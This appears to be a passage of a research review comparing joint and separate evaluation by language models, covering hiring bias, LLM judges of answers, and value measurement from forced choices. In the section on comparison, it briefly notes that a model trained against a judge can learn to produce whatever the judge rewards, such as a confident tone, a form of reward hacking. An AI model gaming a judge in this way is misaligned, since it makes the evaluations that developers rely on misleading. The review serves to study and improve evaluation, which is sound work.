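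Some of that difference came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Rozado's separate ratings slightly favoured women, so salary estimates and merit ratings can show gender bias in opposite directions. Salary estimates may partly reflect what a model has learned about men's and women's actual pay.

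Models' choices also depend on what the person is being chosen for. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose between a man and a woman in a range of situations, always in joint evaluation. For outcomes that benefited the chosen person, such as a promotion or a loan, they chose the woman 56.4% of the time. For harmful outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man only 51.3% of the time, though a consistent preference for women should have made the two figures about equal.

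Bohnet and colleagues also found that comparison makes people pay more attention to performance, but this finding has been tested less in models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) came close to testing it. They made 210 résumés by adding or removing qualifications, so they knew the résumés' relative quality. Four models judged the résumés in six formats, including scores, yes-or-no decisions and comparisons.

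In paired comparisons, all four models were more likely to pick the stronger résumé when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. So joint evaluation can make a model worse at picking the better candidate, at least in one of the two orders. The models Rozado tested mostly favoured the first résumé, so an employer can't assume that position effects always favour the same position.

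Among the formats that gave one overall verdict on a single résumé, 0-to-100 scoring was the most sensitive to changes in qualifications. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when asked for yes-or-no decisions, the model shortlisted every version every time. An employer using only that format would have concluded that the qualifications didn't matter. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of names on scores or shortlisting, but they tested names only in separate evaluation.

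### What a fair replication would need

None of these experiments contradicts the finding in humans, because none repeats its design. The prediction from that finding is that joint evaluation will reduce a bias that appears in separate evaluation. The models Rozado tested showed almost no gender bias when they rated candidates separately, so joint evaluation had little bias to reduce.

A replication would first look for a task on which the model favours one gender in separate evaluation. It would then use the pairs from Bohnet and colleagues, in which a woman with 10 points is compared with a man with 9 or the reverse, and add pairs with equal scores. If names are only tie-breakers, they should affect joint choices when the scores are equal and have little effect when the scores differ. If the model behaves like the human employers, performance should count for more and gender for less in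 joint evaluation than in separate evaluation.

The random draw should be available in both modes, as it was for the human employers. But that means there are two options in separate evaluation and three in joint evaluation, so someone picking an option at random would choose a given candidate 50% of the time in the first and 33% in the second. Asking the model to predict each candidate's second-round score would avoid this problem, because the response scale would be the same in both modes. The researcher could also collect choices, to see what the predicted scores add.

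The prompts would need to state the employer's goal, since a model isn't paid for picking well. As in any comparison of joint and separate evaluation, the joint questions should present the candidates in both orders, and each separate question should be asked in a fresh context. The task should be unfamiliar, and the candidates should have varied backgrounds so that the model is less likely to recognise a fairness test.

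The test would also need far more answers than the human experiment had. Bohnet and colleagues estimated that the effect of gender on selection differed by about 15 points between the modes. With selection shares near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 350 independent answers for each gender in each mode. The answers should come from many different names, tasks and profiles, because repeating one question 350 times would show only how the model treats that particular pair of candidates.

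## Language models as judges of answers

There is rarely an agreed answer about which of two job candidates is better, so hiring experiments can show that joint and separate evaluation give different results, but not which is right. In research on LLM judges, researchers can often assess which is right by checking a judge's verdicts against human labels or testing whether an answer followed the instruction.

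### How developers use a judge's verdicts

To score one answer, a judge reads the instruction, the answer and a description of the scale. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), for example, the scale runs from 0 to 5, a score below 1 means unacceptable, and an answer passes with a score of 4 or higher. When a judge compares two answers, developers often present them in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

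Leaderboards turn many comparisons into a ranking of models. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, while a model whose score is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. If a judge favors a confident tone, models that sound confident will appear stronger than they are.

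Developers also use verdicts in training. They can train a reward model to predict the verdicts and score new answers, or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Best-of-n selection is a simpler use that doesn't require training the model that writes the answers. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the judge ranks highest.

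The format in which a judge assesses answers can change which ones a developer keeps. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had judges assess the same 15,406 answers in five formats: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, comparison with a fixed answer, and a tournament between all the answers to a prompt. When they used one judge's verdicts in each format to select training answers for 10% of the prompts, the selections from two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples, partly because ties were broken at random.

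The effect on the trained models was harder to find. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 versions of a small model. Several formats clearly beat random selection, but none reliably beat another. The experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points.

### The first signs of disagreement

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5 Turbo rate single answers from 1 to 7 and compare pairs of answers, choosing one or calling the two equal. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs for people and 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5.

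Noise and ties could explain much of this disagreement. The figures count every mismatch, including pairs where the ratings were equal but the comparison picked a winner. With three possible outcomes, purely random verdicts would disagree two thirds of the time, but ties were probably common here because GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6. People also agreed with one another on only 62.7% of comparisons, even with half credit when just one side said "equal", and the answers with conflicting verdicts tended to be close in quality.

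A second result is harder to attribute to noise. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each for best-of-n selection. When people compared the selected answers with a reference answer, the comparison-trained system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system led it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained system had the slightly larger lead, 5 points against 4.

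To find out which format gives better verdicts, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on two sets of answer pairs with human labels. One contained 1,131 judgments of ordinary chatbot answers. The other contained 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks more impressive.

| Verdicts that match the human label | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, comparison | Ordinary, separate scores | Ordinary, comparison |
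|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing answers worked worse than scoring them separately on every adversarial test and better on every ordinary one. GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing when it compared adversarial pairs, so it must have favoured the flawed answers. GPT-4o lost much less from comparison, about 2 points, so the strongest current models may lose even less.

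Comparison did better than separate scoring by 3.6 to 12.3 points on another 358 ordinary pairs, even though Jeong and colleagues made ties rare by averaging each score over the judge's probabilities. The separate scores in the earlier test of ordinary answers were whole numbers, so ties could explain the advantage of comparison there.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that judges wrote before choosing the wrong answer in an adversarial pair. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. They argue that comparison strengthens known biases of LLM judges, such as favoring long answers and a confident tone. But their experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much each of these features mattered.

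### Adding distracting features

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* directly tests distracting features, which make an answer more appealing but are irrelevant to the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. The experimenters told another language model to make answers more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, without changing any facts.

The test that found flip rates of 35% for comparisons and 9% for scores used four open-weight judges. After a judge had shown which of two answers it preferred, the experimenters added a distracting feature to the other answer and counted a flip if the judge then preferred that one. Each judge flipped in 32 to 38% of cases with comparisons and 9 to 10% with scores. Judges with 70 billion parameters did no better than judges with 3 billion.

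Coarse scores may explain some of this difference. The answers also came from general conversations, where a clearer or more confident answer may really be better.

A second test avoided having to decide what makes one answer better than another. Its 400 prompts contained formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the judges were told to consider only those rules. When both answers followed all the rules, the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied on 85 to 93% of pairs, but comparisons tied on only 2 to 7%, even though the judges' instructions offered a tie.

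Coarse scores would often tie even if the judge couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, so the most informative pairs are those in which one answer broke some of the rules. Without distracting features, the judge usually identified the better answer in both formats. Rewriting the worse answer to sound assertive made comparison much less accurate when that answer had broken one or two of its three rules, but separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. Coarseness can't explain this result, because a scale too coarse to reflect a difference in tone might also have missed a broken rule, and the separate scores did reflect broken rules.

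When the experimenters made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons. A ranking based on separate scores changed less.

Judges of speech show the effect with an even simpler feature, volume. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) raised the volume of synthesised speech clips by 6 decibels, which doubles the amplitude, and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder one, at rates of 54 to 62%. Their separate scores were less consistent. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical scores but preferred the louder one in comparisons.

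People also preferred the louder clips, 61% of the time, so the judges may have learned this preference from people. Given two sentences with the same meaning, the judges preferred the more elaborate one 71% of the time. Human listeners preferred it 55% of the time, a result that could have been due to chance. Separate scores showed no consistent preference for elaborate wording.

### Winners with nearly equal scores

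A judge may give two answers almost the same score but reliably pick one when comparing them. There may be no real difference between the answers, or the scores may be too coarse to show it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied such cases with 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

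The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet 86.4% of comparisons matched the most common verdict for their question. However, for each judge, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the most common one on eight of the 29 questions. On one question, 56% differed, which is possible because ties counted as a third outcome.

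Yagubyan concludes that comparison can amplify differences in quality that don't exist. The main evidence is that neither set of answers scored significantly higher over all 29 questions. But a judge could prefer GPT-4o's answer on half the questions and GPT-4o mini's on the other half, and the differences would cancel out in that test.

The size of the noise gives a better idea of what the scores can show. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. The difference between two averages of 50 scores therefore has a standard error of

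0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12

This gives a margin of error of about 0.24 points, so a difference of 0.36 would be outside the margin but a difference of 0.19 would not. The judges' scores may therefore have reflected real differences on some questions, even though a single pair of scores would be too noisy to show them. Both sets of answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher.

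A cleaner way to test whether a judge invents differences is to have it compare an answer with itself. Gondara and colleagues did this 4,000 times with each of three judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B declared a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of cases, but Nemotron-3-Nano did so in only 42.3% and strongly favoured the first copy. Some judges can therefore compare answers without inventing a winner, at least when the two answers are identical and the prompt allows ties.

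### Ties that hide real differences

Separate scores can make the opposite mistake and treat answers of different quality as equal. Landesberg's study of 7,000 pairs, from March 2026, measured how much this costs in best-of-n selection. The measure is recovery, or how much of the possible improvement over random selection the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

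Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random picks that the judge achieves. If random picks average 60 points, the best possible picks average 70 and the judge's picks average 66, recovery is 60%. Recovery was 21.1% when GPT-5 scored answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them directly.

Most of this improvement came from the 3,662 pairs (59.8% of the total) in which GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference labels favoured one of them. Direct comparison picked the right answer in 78.5% of these pairs, while a random tie-break would have been right half the time. With ties counted as half right, accuracy over all pairs rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. The tied pairs account for roughly 0.598 × (78.5 − 50) ≈ 17 of those 20 percentage points.

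GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, so its scores lost information. This makes the result weaker evidence about joint versus separate evaluation. Seeing both answers may have helped GPT-5, but a response scale that produced fewer ties might have helped too.

Comparing answers doesn't always improve selection. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with an obviously bad answer, which raised the recovery figures. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring for GPT-4.1 mini and, in a small trial, for GPT-5. A better judge can also do well without comparisons. With separate scores for four answers, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%.

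Offering more numbers helps less than one might expect. With about four answers per prompt, Gondara and colleagues found a tie for the top score in 77 to 78% of prompts when the judge could only accept or reject, 60 to 66% with five points, and 40 to 47% on a scale from 0 to 100. They also worked out how many levels a judge effectively uses:

effective levels = 1 / (probability that two random answers get the same score)

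For DeepSeek, that probability was 0.240 on the five-point scale and 0.143 on the scale from 0 to 100, which gives 4.2 and 7.0 effective levels. The longer scale had about twenty times as many numbers but less than twice as many effective levels, because DeepSeek gave almost every answer a score that was a multiple of five.

### Grading two answers in the same prompt

Unlike the studies of choices and separate scores, *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) came close to changing only the evaluation mode. Whitehouse and colleagues asked judges to grade answers in 47 language varieties on how much they read like the work of a native speaker. In one condition, the judge graded a single answer from 1 to 5. In another, it saw two answers to the same prompt and graded each on the same scale. Whitehouse and colleagues used these grades to work out which answer was better, rather than asking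 the judge to choose.

They also tested a third condition, in which the judge saw one answer along with three graded examples. Averaging their results for eight judges gives:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy of grades (macro-F1) | Correct win, loss or tie |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 41.5% |
| One answer and three graded examples | 30.6 | 41.7% |
| Two answers | 35.9 | 56.8% |

Macro-F1 measures how well the judge's grades match people's. It weights the five grades equally and has a maximum of 100. Seeing two answers improved both measures for all eight judges. The answers, the grading guidelines and the scale stayed the same, so a switch from ratings to choices can't explain the improvement.

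The human graders also saw and rated both answers together, so judges in the two-answer condition may have matched them better partly because they worked under the same conditions. Collecting human grades for single answers would show how much of the advantage remains. The judge also wrote both grades in one reply, so its first grade could affect its second.

The evaluability hypothesis predicts that reference information will help separate judgments more than joint ones. The grading guidelines, which described what each grade meant, allow a rough test. Adding them raised the average macro-F1 by 4.3 points for single answers but by only 0.7 for pairs, which reduced the advantage of joint grading from 13.0 to 9.4 points. The three graded examples reduced it further. But neither the guidelines nor the examples did much to help judges that saw one answer at a time rank the two correctly, perhaps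 because knowing what a 4 looks like doesn't help to distinguish two answers that both deserve a 4.

Showing a judge more than two answers might give it more information, but could also make its verdict depend on which other answers are shown. When Llama 3 judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* ranked three answers, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17% of cases. Reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first.

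### PREPAIR: judge alone, then compare

Jeong and colleagues designed a method called PREPAIR to keep the benefits of comparison while making judges less vulnerable to distracting features. It has three steps:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer, and writes an assessment of that answer.
2. In a separate prompt, it does the same for the second answer.
3. It compares the two answers with both assessments in view and picks the better one.

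The first two steps are separate evaluation and the third is joint. In one example, the instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 explained its reasoning with both answers in view, it chose the list because it was broader. When it assessed the list alone, it pointed out that the instruction was to give one example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

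On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, from 85.9% to 86.2%, because it was already high.

The method seems to work because it hides the other answer from the judge. In a control condition, the judge had to explain each answer individually but could see both, and accuracy rose only to 37.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.7% for GPT-4o mini. Similarly, telling models to treat each outcome as independent did not produce separate ratings in Marks and Vollberg's list condition.

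PREPAIR takes more requests than plain comparison, but a developer can reuse each assessment across comparisons. Ranking four answers takes six comparisons, one for each pair, and PREPAIR adds only four assessments. If the developer runs each comparison in both orders, PREPAIR raises the total from 12 requests to 16.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PREPAIR and largely confirmed the pattern. Across 11 open-weight judges, PREPAIR raised average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 61.7% to 71.5%. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points on three other sets of pairs and rose by 3.2 points on a fourth. With better instructions alone, the judges reached 67.8% on the adversarial pairs, so a developer can get much of the benefit without separate assessments.

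Shi and colleagues got the best results by showing the judge a good answer written by GPT-4o and explaining how to use it as a standard. This raised accuracy to 74.9% on the adversarial pairs and 79.1% on average over the five sets, compared with 74.0% for PREPAIR. The judges in this test were less capable than GPT-4o, so the example answer may also have supplied knowledge they lacked.

### TrustJudge: use all the probabilities

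PREPAIR changes what the judge sees, while TrustJudge, the method developed by Wang and colleagues, changes how a developer reads the judge's output. Its target is score-comparison inconsistency, which occurs when a judge's scores and comparisons don't fit together. If S_x and S_y are the scores of two answers, and C is 1 when x wins the comparison, −1 when y wins and 0 for a tie, then a pair is inconsistent if any of these is true:

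- S_x > S_y and C ≤ 0
- S_x < S_y and C ≥ 0
- S_x = S_y and C ≠ 0

To make ties rarer, TrustJudge has the judge score answers on a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one. It then averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using only the score the judge printed. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 before averaging, and converts the result back to the five-point scale.

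A five-point example shows what the averaging does. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives answer Y a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score for both is 4, so an ordinary judge would call them equal. Their average scores are different:

X: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

Y: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6

TrustJudge treats comparisons in a similar way. Suppose that with X first, the judge gives X an 80% chance of winning, Y 15% and a tie 5%. With Y first, it gives X 40%, Y 50% and a tie 10%. The usual method counts this as a tie because each order has a different winner. TrustJudge adds the probabilities, which gives X 1.20, Y 0.65 and a tie 0.15, so X wins. An alternative version uses the result from the order whose text is more predictable to the judge.

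For Llama-3.1-70B, inconsistency fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs, and averaging over the probabilities alone achieved about three quarters of that drop. For GPT-4o, the full method reduced inconsistency from 28.0% to 22.6%. Accuracy improved much less. The share of Llama's comparisons that matched the human-checked verdict rose from 80.4% to 81.6%. A judge can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate because a preference for confident answers could affect both its scores and its comparisons.

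The finer scores helped in training. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train two small models on preferences derived from scores. Switching from ordinary five-point scores to averaged 100-point scores raised one model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 20.9% to 24.2% and the other's from 15.1% to 18.8%.

The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. For that reason, Jeong and colleagues couldn't use it with Claude 3 Haiku. A developer without the probabilities can have the judge score the same answer many times and average the results, as Yagubyan did, but this costs more.

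### When comparison helps and when it misleads

Comparing answers makes it easier for a judge to act on small differences, which helps when the answers differ mainly in quality. Landesberg found that, on pairs to which GPT-5 had given equal scores, its comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. Comparison misleads when the answers are equally good, or when the worse one is more appealing in some irrelevant way.

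Greater sensitivity can't fully explain these mistakes. If seeing both answers magnified every difference equally, it would break ties but wouldn't turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. In the formatting test, an assertive rewrite often misled judges that compared answers but had little effect on separate scores. Position effects don't explain this, because they were present with or without the rewrite. Comparing the answers must have given tone more influence relative to the formatting rules.

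The evaluability hypothesis plausibly explains this. A judge that sees only one answer can easily check whether it has three paragraphs, but has more difficulty telling whether it is unusually confident. Tone should therefore affect judgments more in joint evaluation. By the same reasoning, comparison should help most when quality is hard to judge from a single answer, as it may be for native-like writing in 47 language varieties.

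The harm also depends on whether errors cancel out. *Pair Difficulty Matters* tested six judges on school texts that people had already ranked or scored. Judges that more often kept the same verdict when two texts of very different quality were swapped produced more accurate rankings (a correlation of 0.90), but consistency on close pairs predicted accuracy poorly (0.25). On one set of texts, Gemma-3-4B kept the same verdict on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. Averaging over many pairs in both orders removed much of the inconsistency.

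A preference for confident answers doesn't average out in this way, because it pushes every verdict in the same direction. It also becomes more harmful in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. Ordinary pairs could then come to resemble the adversarial pairs, in which the more appealing answer is not the better one.

The final experiment in *MENLO* gives some reason for caution. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model using a judge that graded two answers at a time. Human raters agreed that the model's answers had improved, but LLM judges overestimated the improvement by 0.6 points. The experiment doesn't show whether distracting features caused the overestimate, or whether a judge that graded one answer at a time would have avoided it.

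## Forced choices as a measure of moral and other values

Researchers can check an LLM judge's verdicts against human labels, but they have no answer key for a language model's values. They usually infer these values from a large number of choices, and many of the most prominent measurements use only joint evaluation. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers for each pair. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), models read about two people's past actions and judge which person is morally better.

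*MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, uses both modes. It asks models to agree or disagree with single moral statements, and then to pick the more moral of two. A model that agrees with a statement earns that statement's average human rating, out of 5, while a correct choice between two statements earns one point. The totals are in different units, so they can't show how much a model's answers differ between the two modes.

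### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most influential of these measurements in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models about 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They typically asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones.

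They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed the idea in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In each comparison, the outcome with the higher draw wins:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

As before, Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

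Suppose the outcomes are that a child recovers from a fatal illness, a village gets clean water, and a museum gets a new wing. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each a variance of ½, so that the denominator is 1. The model picks the water over the museum 84% of the time and the child over the water 69% of the time. Φ(1.0) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so if the museum is at 0, the water is at 1.0 and the child is 0.5 higher, at 1.5. The scale predicts that the model will pick the child over the museum in Φ(1.5) ≈ 93% of choices.

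Such a scale predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three random outcomes was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that emerge with scale.

Their best-known result concerns exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

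U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan.

A rate like that can come from a weak preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With a = 0.1 and a difference in b of 0.23, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. But if the denominator inside Φ is again 1, the model would favour Japan in only Φ(0.23) ≈ 59% of choices between equal numbers of lives. These values are invented, and GPT-4o's preference may be much stronger, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model chose each option.

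### What the fitted scale assumes

The formula assumes that an outcome has the same μ and σ whatever the model compares it with, and that the two draws in a comparison are independent. The evaluability hypothesis contradicts the first assumption, because it implies that seeing 900 patients next to 300 changes how good 300 looks.

Suppose the model in the example picks the child over the museum only 60% of the time, instead of the predicted 93%. No set of utilities can then reproduce all three percentages. Allowing the variances to differ, as Mazeika and colleagues do, doesn't fix this, because the formula still requires at least 69%, the smaller of the other two percentages.

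The usual measure of fit would miss this problem. A rough compromise scale with equal variances predicts 72% for water over museum, 53% for child over water and 75% for child over museum. The actual figures are 84%, 69% and 60%, but every prediction is on the correct side of 50%. Mazeika and colleagues measure accuracy by whether the scale predicts the preferred outcome in each pair, so this scale would score 100%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a similar accuracy check, with a threshold of 85%, before testing whether fitted utilities predict behaviour.

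Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or put unrelated software logs before the questions. In every version, though, the model saw two outcomes together. A good fit therefore shows that a model's joint choices are broadly consistent with one another, but not whether its separate judgments would produce the same ranking.

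### Indifference and fixed letters

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference always gives the same letter in a forced choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000, so it was reading the options. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as choosing each option 50% of the time, and this improved the fit for a wide range of models.

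Won and colleagues showed that the same averaging can hide a position effect. They also found that whether a model picks the same letter when the options are swapped may also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. They asked nine models about 18 value dilemmas, 20 times in each order, and counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. A model that answered at random would be counted as locked on about 34% of dilemmas.

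| Share of dilemmas locked | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | no usable answers | 22% |

Sonnet's 50% could be chance, but the other two figures in the first column are probably too high for that. Won and colleagues also measured how far each model's choices were from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek scored 0.06 through the original client and 0.63 with reasoning enabled, so an auditor using the original client would have called it neutral on almost everything.

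Won and colleagues' results make it risky to interpret a model always choosing the same letter as indifference, though they don't claim that the answers with reasoning are the model's true values. The car test is a good way to check, since an indifferent model should switch when one option becomes much better, while a model that ignores the options will keep giving the same letter.

Whether a model chooses at all can depend on the setup. Opus refused to make 10.3% of the choices when called through the direct API and none when called through the original client. In a separate test, adding an agent-style system prompt to the API requests eliminated its refusals.

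### When a model may stay neutral

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives, asking GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in 100% of comparisons.

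Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias depends on how the question is asked. The measured bias does, but the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. When a prompt names two countries, equality is clearly the respectable answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly, even though its choices showed one. Both formats put two countries side by side, so the experiment compares response scales and doesn't test the effect of evaluation mode.

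A neutral option can also change how well two measurements of the same values agree. *Mind the Gap* compares the stated and revealed values of 24 models. A model's stated values come from choosing between two of 16 values in the abstract, such as privacy and truthfulness, and its revealed values come from choosing between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The paper measures agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

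The correlation varied widely between models when both parts forced a choice. Allowing "Equal Preference" or "Depends" only for stated values raised it considerably, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers in both parts lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

The rankings leave out neutral answers, which explains much of this pattern. Models were neutral on 48.2 to 100% of the stated comparisons, so the middle condition ranks values using only the comparisons in which a model picked a side. In the last condition, some models were also neutral on most of the dilemmas, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking. The stated and revealed values both come from joint evaluation, so the gap between them isn't a mode gap, and closing it wouldn't show that separate judgments agree.

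### One ordering or several

Inconsistent choices could be noise around one ranking, or they could mean that no single ranking exists. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), using seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. One set came from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The others were jokes, US cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life.

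Their test uses a rule that holds for any single scale with the same kind of noise on every item. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x's win rate against z must be at least the higher of those two rates. In the example, the child should beat the museum at least 84% of the time, so a figure of 60% is 24 points too low.

Chawla and colleagues found shortfalls too large for sampling noise to explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when they held the wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

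A shortfall alone doesn't refute the method used by Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula allows the noise to differ between outcomes, so its predictions can break the rule. Cycles are stronger evidence against the method, because the formula implies that the outcome with the higher μ always wins more than half the time. No choice of variances can therefore produce a cycle like the one with the athlete.

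Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself. This could explain the three percentages that defeated the single scale:

| Ordering, best to worst | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Child, water, museum | 60% |
| Water, museum, child | 24% |
| Museum, child, water | 9% |
| Museum, water, child | 7% |

The child ranks above the water in the first and third orderings (69%), the water ranks above the museum in the first two (84%), and the child ranks above the museum only in the first (60%).

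To test the idea, they fitted up to five noisy orderings to some pairs and predicted the model's choices on the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. They also calculated how many orderings a model effectively used, where π is each ordering's share:

effective number = exp(−Σ π ln π)

Human answers to the Moral Machine split into three orderings of whom to protect, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6 orderings. The most common ordering protected children and pregnant women, and the second protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The effective number was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B.

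However, several orderings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. Four of the seven models also needed more than one ordering for city populations, which have a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. It was confused about Denver's population, and a model could be confused about a moral case in the same way.

The comparison itself could also produce these results. An athlete and an executive differ mainly in occupation, while an executive and an old woman also differ in age and sex. If each pairing draws attention to a different attribute, choices can form a cycle even if the model has only one set of values. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as a possible cause but focus on mixtures. Rating each person separately would help, because separate ratings can't depend on who the other person is.

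### Whether moral choices form a ranking

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests the structure of moral choices more strictly. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, with the violations drawn from seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling many answers.

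They checked each set against three accounts of how a consistent judge might choose. The running example, with its figures of 69%, 84% and 60%, passes two of them:

| Account | Example | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | Passes | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | Fails | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Passes | 13 of 60 |

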